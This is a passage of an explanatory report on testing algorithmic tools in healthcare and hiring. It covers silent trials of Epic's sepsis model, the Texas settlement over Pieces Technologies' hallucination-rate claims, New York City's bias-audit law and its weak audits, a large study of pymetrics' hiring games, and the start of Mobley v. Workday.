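False alarms remained common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. Per 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model caught about 25 cases, missed 16 and raised 165 false alarms. At MetroHealth, a public safety-net system in Cleveland, it caught about 11, missed 7 and raised 40 false alarms. The required threshold was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

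The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the less accurate original.

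### Silent trials

Wong and colleagues had to test the new version while it was already alerting staff, because the hospitals depended on an alarm for patient care. This can distort the results, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which their definition of sepsis required. The alert is then more likely to count as correct. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

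A silent trial avoids the problem. The hospital runs the tool on current patients and stores the scores without showing them to clinicians, then compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, did this before deciding whether to use Epic's new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024.

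The same predictions had different AUCs under three standard definitions of sepsis: 0.89 under the one used to train the model, 0.94 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of patients counted as having sepsis. A vendor that chose the definition after seeing the results could therefore report a higher AUC without changing the model.

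The hospitals tested the model before nurses had to answer any alerts. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it detected 82% of sepsis cases under the definition used to train it, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21% of all encounters, and only about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, ran the new version silently without training it on local data. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 with the usual method, which uses one score per stay. That score was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis.

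When they instead tested each hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. False alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to 0.84, when they assessed individual predictions over eight hours, but they used a locally trained model and a different calculation. A hospital should choose the method that matches how its staff will receive the alerts.

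The Tufts results also differed by age. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged about 32% of those over 69 but fewer than 1% of those under 34, at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for initial evaluation. Some difference is reasonable because older patients are more likely to have sepsis, but a ward full of elderly patients would get far more false alarms than staff would expect from the hospital-wide average.

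These tests required reliable outcome records, people who could analyse them, and time, but not access to the vendor's code. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past encounters to train the model, then collected silent scores for more than five months. Smaller hospitals may lack the staff for this, and tests of rarer outcomes need more patients. Testing an alarm only after it goes live costs less at the start, but it puts patients at risk from errors before the hospital knows how common they are.

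A hospital has to compare the treatment and survival of similar patients with and without the alarm to learn whether it benefits them. A silent trial cannot show this because nobody acts on the alerts.

### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

The sepsis researchers could extract outcomes from patients' records automatically, but errors in a written summary are harder to count. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Such software can "hallucinate", or produce statements that the patient's record does not support.

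Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*. The two limits are equal, and it is unclear from the labels how a critical error differs from a severe one.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. The state alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces said the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* in Becker's Hospital Review. The allegations remain unproven.

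Pieces paid no money under the settlement, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The company must give customers correct information about its products' accuracy and make sure hospital staff who use the products understand how far to rely on them.

A hospital would struggle to confirm the low rate of severe hallucinations that Pieces advertised. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check would require 25,000 hours.

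Finding evidence against the claim could take far less work. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have about a 1% chance of containing a severe hallucination. A hospital that found one would have good reason to doubt the advertised rate, provided it and Pieces had agreed beforehand on what counts as severe.

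## New York City's bias-audit law

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits in 2020, and a vendor that expected a bad result could have declined to be audited. New York City tried to make such audits compulsory with Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021. The law forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms in *Null Compliance*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making and two delays.

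### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that helps substantially with a hiring decision or replaces human judgement in making it. The city's final rule, printed with the statute in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), defines substantial help narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it uses the tool's output in one of these ways:

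- It considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Whether the law applies therefore depends on the employer's hiring process as well as on the software. Suppose two firms license the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and a work sample 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives the score and the recruiter's rating 50% each. It needs no audit as long as it never uses the score to overrule the recruiter, even though the score counts for more than at the first firm. Each firm decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

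The law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of old résumés or invites people to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Only someone who has applied for a specific position counts as a candidate.

### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each demographic group. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor instead calculates each demographic group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

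The auditor must do this for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which makes 23 ratios. The federal guidelines do not require the combinations. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate.

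The audit compares how often each group scores above the median, but few employers interview the top half of their applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take a test, and 250 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the impact ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.43. Before the city chose the median, pymetrics had set itself a stricter standard by testing its models at both the 50th and 70th percentiles.

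The law asks nothing about age or disability, or about whether the scores predict how well anyone does the job.

Before it uses a tool, the employer must post the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their rates and ratios, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it starts using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, which can be a general statement on its website. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

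### No result is a failing one

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool passes men at twice the rate of women can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP's guidance states that the law requires no specific action on the results. One of the city's own examples of an audit concerns a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33, and the rule attaches no consequence to that number. (The example has only 12 Asian women, so three of them scored above the median.)

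Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts the city's guidance with an amended state human rights law, whose test includes whether a practice with a less discriminatory effect would have met the employer's need. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 and does nothing may therefore comply with the bias-audit law but create evidence for a discrimination case under another law.

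The employer is responsible for having the audit done, and DCWP's guidance states that the vendor is not. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. They add that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. The employer is therefore legally responsible for an audit that it often cannot carry out without the vendor's help.

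The vendor may arrange the audit itself and collect data from its customers, and in one of the rule's examples the employer asks the vendor for an audit. But if that audit is inadequate, the city fines the employer. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job or per applicant.

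### Who counts as an independent auditor

Under the city's rule, auditors are not independent if they have ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They are also not independent if, at any point during the audit, they work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either.

The independence requirement excludes a vendor's staff, its investors and the consultant who helped to build the product. The audited side still controls most of what makes an audit independent, because the employer or vendor can choose the auditor, pay the fee and supply the data. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so nobody checks an auditor's competence beforehand. ORCAA and the Northeastern team would probably both have qualified, although their audits differed greatly in depth.

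The law requires a new audit every year, which also gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. An auditor hoping for next year's contract stands to lose money by being difficult, but this does not seem to count as a stake in the vendor under the rule.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

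A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, so the researchers don't conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it, or sent its notices by email, which the law allows. It may also have broken the law by using a covered tool without an audit, or by having the audit done and deciding that publishing it was too risky. These cases look the same from outside, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

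Employers have good reason not to publish their audit results. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. An employer with a poor result therefore has the most to gain from deciding that its tool isn't covered, or from giving the tool's score slightly less weight so that the law no longer applies.

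This makes the published results a biased sample. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. That may mean that hiring tools rarely produce large gaps, or that employers rarely publish the audits that find them.

### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set, made up of every audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Gerchick works for the ACLU, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring software, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the figures.

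Searching for the audits took hundreds of hours because the city doesn't collect them in one place. Some employers posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved a copy. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 4% of ratios fell below 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 23 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one below 0.8.

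Small numbers may also explain many of the low ratios. In another of the city's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. In the real audits, none of the low ratios came from comparing men with women, where the groups are largest. Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each set of results (by sex, by race, or by both together) and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets. In 41% of those, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% had no clear pattern. The 53% is therefore weak evidence that half of these tools discriminate. It does show that many employers published a ratio below the usual warning level, and the law required nothing further of them.

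Many reports also omitted basic facts or contained errors. The researchers could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%. Ratios above 1 appeared in 54%, which is impossible under the city's formula because it divides by the highest rate. Most of these came from one auditor, which had combined its data in a way that sometimes made a lower-scoring group the baseline.

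### Pooled data and invented data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. The records may come from several employers, which need not be hiring for similar jobs. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a single employer's results. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and one employer contributed 100 of each. At that employer the tool passes 50 men and 25 women, a ratio of 0.5. If it passes half of the other men and half of the other women, the pooled ratio is 0.995. The employer can lawfully post that figure as the audit of its tool. Averaging over different jobs can hide gaps in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came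 from the employer that posted it.

This is quite different from what the law's early supporters described. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the draft rules, said the law required employers to account for how their systems behave toward "the actual population of job seekers".

The researchers also found identical results under different employers' names, which they call silent duplicates. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some calculations. DCI Consulting Group, which HireVue had hired for its own bias audit in 2023, conducted all the audits with duplicates. The researchers could not always establish the cause, and the employers may have lawfully pooled their data. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit may be seeing figures that also appear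 in Pfizer's.

If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, which DCWP defines only as data that is not historical. To allow "flexibility", the department set no standards for test data and asks only that the summary explain where it came from. About 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough invented applicants every group's ratio comes out close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Another report's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

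### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants usually do not have to state their race or sex, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several, the people with missing information far outnumbered those who had provided it. The auditor must report how many people have missing information but leaves them out of the ratios. DCWP also forbids auditors to estimate people's race or sex.

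Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a result. Let *s* be the number of applicants from a group whom the tool selected, *n* the number who applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower figure is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the higher one is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

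Suppose a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, the most-selected group has a rate of 0.5, and another 50 applicants did not state their group. The published impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If all 50 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, the rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and the ratio 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6, and the ratio 1.2. (This group would then be the most selected, so under the city's formula its ratio would be 1 and the other group's would fall to 0.83.)

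For the real audits that reported how many people were missing, this method showed that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This worst-case estimate assigns every unknown applicant to the group under study, which cannot be true of all the groups at once, and assumes that the tool rejected them all while the other groups' rates stayed the same.

The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The share of ratios that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28%. They doubt this assumption is realistic, because studies of how employers collect such data suggest that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who give it. Even under this assumption, the tool could have rejected all the unknown applicants assigned to a group.

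But the vendor or employer normally knows whom the tool selected, including people who did not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for these people, which the law does not require. In the example, suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants. At worst, all 30 rejected applicants belong to the group in question and none of the 20 selected do. The table shows how much knowing this rate narrows the range.

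| What is assumed or known about the 50 applicants | Lowest impact ratio | Highest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so all could belong to the group | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| 20% belong to the group, as among known applicants | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The tool selected 20 of them, and any could belong to the group | 0.62 | 1.00 |

### One problem or seventeen

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can rarely tell whether a tool scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and that 75% of the calls never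 reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has ruled on. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The city had reached its count without following its own enforcement workbook or consulting its technology office.

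The 32 companies came from lists compiled by the ACLU and by researchers at Cornell University. All of them had published something, so neither count covers employers that had not.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply if most callers can't get through. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews of published audits. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under this law and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA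 Piper's on the main findings.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that stressed enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, says the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The note also lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

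The changes that WilmerHale describes give the department more capacity to enforce the law, but whether a tool is covered still depends on how much weight the employer gives its scores. Officials would have to examine the hiring process itself to check what an employer says about that weight. DCWP agreed in its reply to the Comptroller to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more often.

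### A public record or false reassurance

Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for algorithm audits and adding to what the public knows about some hiring tools. The public did learn more about HireVue's tools. ORCAA's 2020 report on HireVue gave no pass rates, but three years later several of the company's customers were posting results by race and sex that anyone could download. Gerchick and colleagues could find the duplicates, impossible ratios and random scores only because employers had published their audits.

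The audit market is small. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which (Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. The customer decides what counts as good work, beyond a legal minimum that the city has barely enforced. An auditor that insists on using the employer's own data, or on testing at the employer's actual cut-off, charges for extra work that the law doesn't require and that may make the result look worse.

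The more serious criticism is that the audits reassure people who never look at the tables. When the law took effect, an NBC News headline said companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. An online dashboard for the vendor Beamery marked every result green for "clear", based only on test data. BABL AI declared that a tool from the vendor Eightfold had "passed" in audits that lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had declared that a tool failed.

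The existence of a Local Law 144 audit gives a buyer almost no evidence that a tool is fair, because a tool can have one whatever its results. The tables can be useful if they show real candidates, reasonably large groups and few people of unknown race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws also require results at the cut-offs employers use, a clear account of whose data went into the audit, and a public archive that keeps old reports. An employer could publish the first two now, since it sets its own cut-offs and can ask the auditor what share of the data came from its own applicants.

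## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

New York City's rules let an auditor pool a tool's results from many employers and many kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much disparity this pooling can hide. The researchers obtained four years of results from pymetrics, the vendor whose games and bias checks the Northeastern team had audited in 2020. The pooled results met the four-fifths rule, but about one in ten of the positions the researchers could test separately failed it for Black applicants.

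### How the researchers got the data

The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, and the model for each position scored their play from 0 to 1. The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations, as pymetrics advised. The models recommended 58% of applicants at the average position.

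pymetrics shared the data voluntarily, and the paper names no funder. The researchers, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, published their agreement with the company. It gave pymetrics 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no power to change or block the findings. However, pymetrics could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. They also agreed not to pass the data on and to delete it when their access ended, which it did in December 2025. Their code is public, but other researchers would need pymetrics' permission to run it on the same records.

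Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 200 people from each of two groups apply for each.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
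| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 pass (50%) | 140 of 200 pass (70%) | 0.71 for group A |
| Finance job | 100 of 200 pass (50%) | 60 of 200 pass (30%) | 0.60 for group B |
| Both jobs together | 200 of 400 pass (50%) | 200 of 400 pass (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, even though its pooled ratio is perfect. A member of group B who wanted the finance job gains nothing from the group's success at the warehouse. Under the federal guidelines, adverse impact is assessed one job at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues consider a pooled ratio an improper, or at least incomplete, way to apply them.

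In the pymetrics data, the pooled rates were close together, but the results for single positions were not:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
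| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Averaging over similar jobs hid gaps too. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. Comparing only men with women would have revealed little, since 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

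Bana told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that offsetting gaps like those in the warehouse example were "roughly the pattern we found". A large gap at one position can also disappear when most of the others have small gaps, and the counts suggest that this dilution also played a large part. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants, white applicants should have fallen below the line at more than four of them.

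Some widely reported figures from the study are slightly wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, puts the share of applicants who sought a position where the tool discriminated against their group at 26% for Black people and 15% for Asian people. In the paper, those are percentages of applications. The percentages of applicants are higher, at 31% and 19%, because one person can apply to several positions.

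Stanford HAI also says that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had recommended them at the most-favoured group's rate. The paper's figures are 11,513 for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants, counting only positions with adverse impact. That is 29 extra recommendations for every 100 Black applications to those positions and 25 for every 100 Asian ones, so most of these gaps were not borderline.

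### Earlier audits of the same tool

The favourable ratios that Webster cited from Kassir and colleagues came from pymetrics' own researchers, who had averaged over 60 models. The auditor BABL AI reached a similar result for New York's law by reviewing tests that pymetrics had done. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gives an overall verdict of "PASS" and pooled ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants in 2022, the last year that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

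Nothing suggests that those calculations were wrong. Bommasani and colleagues found almost the same pooled ratios, so the disagreement is about whether a pooled ratio answers an employer's question. Bana told Smith that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice and that buyers tend to take audit findings at face value.

The pre-release checks that the Northeastern team confirmed do not contradict these results, because pymetrics ran them on past players, not on the people who later applied. The researchers do not know what caused the gaps. Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it more cautiously. The employees pymetrics used to train each model may also have included few Black or Asian people.

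### Chance and small positions

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. This is partly why they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

At the remaining positions, a ratio below 0.8 counted only if the gap was also statistically significant. The test divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

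*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the groups' combined selection rate. A gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96. In the finance example, *z* is 4.1. If only 20 people from each group had applied and the selection rates had not changed, *z* would be 1.3, and the position would not count despite its ratio of 0.6.

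Even a fair position has a small chance of being flagged by this test, and those chances add up over hundreds of positions. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. It is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results on average, or roughly 4 out of 82. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

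The correction does not remove every effect of luck. The researchers compared each group with the group that had the highest selection rate for that position, and a small group can have the highest rate by chance, which makes every other group look worse. But this should have affected Hispanic and Black applicants about equally, because they submitted similar numbers of applications (roughly 133,000 and 155,000). Using the same procedure for both, the researchers found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in 6 positions and against Black applicants in 82, so luck cannot explain most of the 82.

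Missing data are a bigger worry, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected, since some of those applicants must be Black or Asian and the researchers could not test positions where too few people answered. That is reasonable for the totals, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race play the games differently from those who state it.

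### Rejected by every employer

The study also looked at what happens to people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. They worry that this could lead to systemic rejection, in which a person gets a "do not recommend" for every position they apply to.

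Some people will be rejected from every position they apply to even if every employer decides independently. If three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%, and the decisions are independent, 6% of the people who apply to all three would be rejected from all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers calculated this baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people had actually applied to, then compared it with the actual outcomes.

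The systemic rejection rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. News reports have widely quoted the 4% figure, but it represents only about 21 people.

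Part of the explanation is that different companies shared 42 of the models, and a shared model gives an applicant the same score each time. However, few people applied to two employers that used the same model. A more common cause may be that pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days. One bad result would affect every application the person made through pymetrics in that time, even where the models differed.

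To see whether some people were unsuited to every job, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 of them. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models, though not necessarily for jobs they wanted or were qualified for. In a more realistic version, applicants tried only models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications. They needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

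### Whether the shared vendor is to blame

Employers with separate screening might also reject the same people, if those people were weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this with data from an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani's team grouped résumés that shared a name and other personal details, and treated each group as one applicant. The share of applicants rejected by every company was close to the baseline. For applicants with four applications, it was 28.9%, against an expected 33.3%.

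This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, while the economists designed their fictitious applicants' résumés to be about equally appealing. Independent employers who all judged ability well would reject many of the same real applicants. The researchers had no measure of ability, and they acknowledge that this limits their finding about repeated rejection. The study shows that outcomes are linked across pymetrics' customers, but not how much of the link comes from sharing a vendor. A stronger test would send the same real applicants through one vendor's tools and through several vendors' tools.

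No single employer could have discovered the link. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. About 6% of the applicants are rejected by all three if the decisions are independent, but 40% are if the employers all use one model. Each employer sees a 40% rejection rate in both cases, and its impact ratios can be the same too. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) argues that regulators should look for repeated rejection, because individual firms cannot fully observe their competitors' decisions. pymetrics could see repeated rejections because it gave each applicant one identity across all its customers.

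### How far the findings reach

These gaps do not prove unlawful discrimination, since an employer can still defend a valid test. Bommasani and colleagues had no records of job performance, so they could not tell whether the models picked good employees or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Stanford HAI's statement that the tool "discriminated" therefore goes beyond the evidence if read in the legal sense. Its statement that such tools "increase racial bias" has even less support, because the study did not compare the tools' results with how the same employers would have hired without them.

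American law would not apply to many of these positions, because only 55% of the employers were in North America and the most common city in the data was London. The four-fifths rule is still a reasonable benchmark, since pymetrics uses it, but the study cannot show how many of the 82 positions could lead to a claim in the United States.

The researchers also did not see whom the employers hired. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. This assumption is plausible, but they cite other research in which employers filling jobs with fewer applications shortlisted 18% to 31% of the candidates ranked in the bottom half. The 40,000 lost recommendations therefore can't be read as a count of lost interviews.

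HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* points out that the findings come from one vendor, and that games are a popular but not dominant way to screen applicants. Gaps could be smaller or larger in tools that score résumés or interviews. The problem with averaging applies to every type of tool because it comes from the arithmetic.

The data are also four years old, and the pooled results have since changed. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for customers and applicants, presents BABL AI's audit of results from 2024. Among the larger racial groups, Black applicants now had the highest selection rate, at 59%, and Asian applicants had the lowest ratio, at 0.91. The summary calls the company's tools "fair and unbiased", but the attached audit states that BABL AI did not certify the model as "bias-free". Because the audit again pools all positions, employers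 cannot tell from it whether the gaps at individual positions have closed. Bommasani told Smith that vendors should measure adverse impact for each model and that employers should ask for those figures when buying.

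## Mobley v. Workday and who holds the evidence

Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics' results because the company chose to share them. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence during discovery, when each side may demand documents and data. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in San Francisco, has tested how much discovery can reveal about a vendor's hiring software. The court has ruled that the applicants suing Workday may not see its bias tests and must get other applicants' records from the employers. It has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

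Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that other applicants have joined him and that they added a claim of sex discrimination in 2026.

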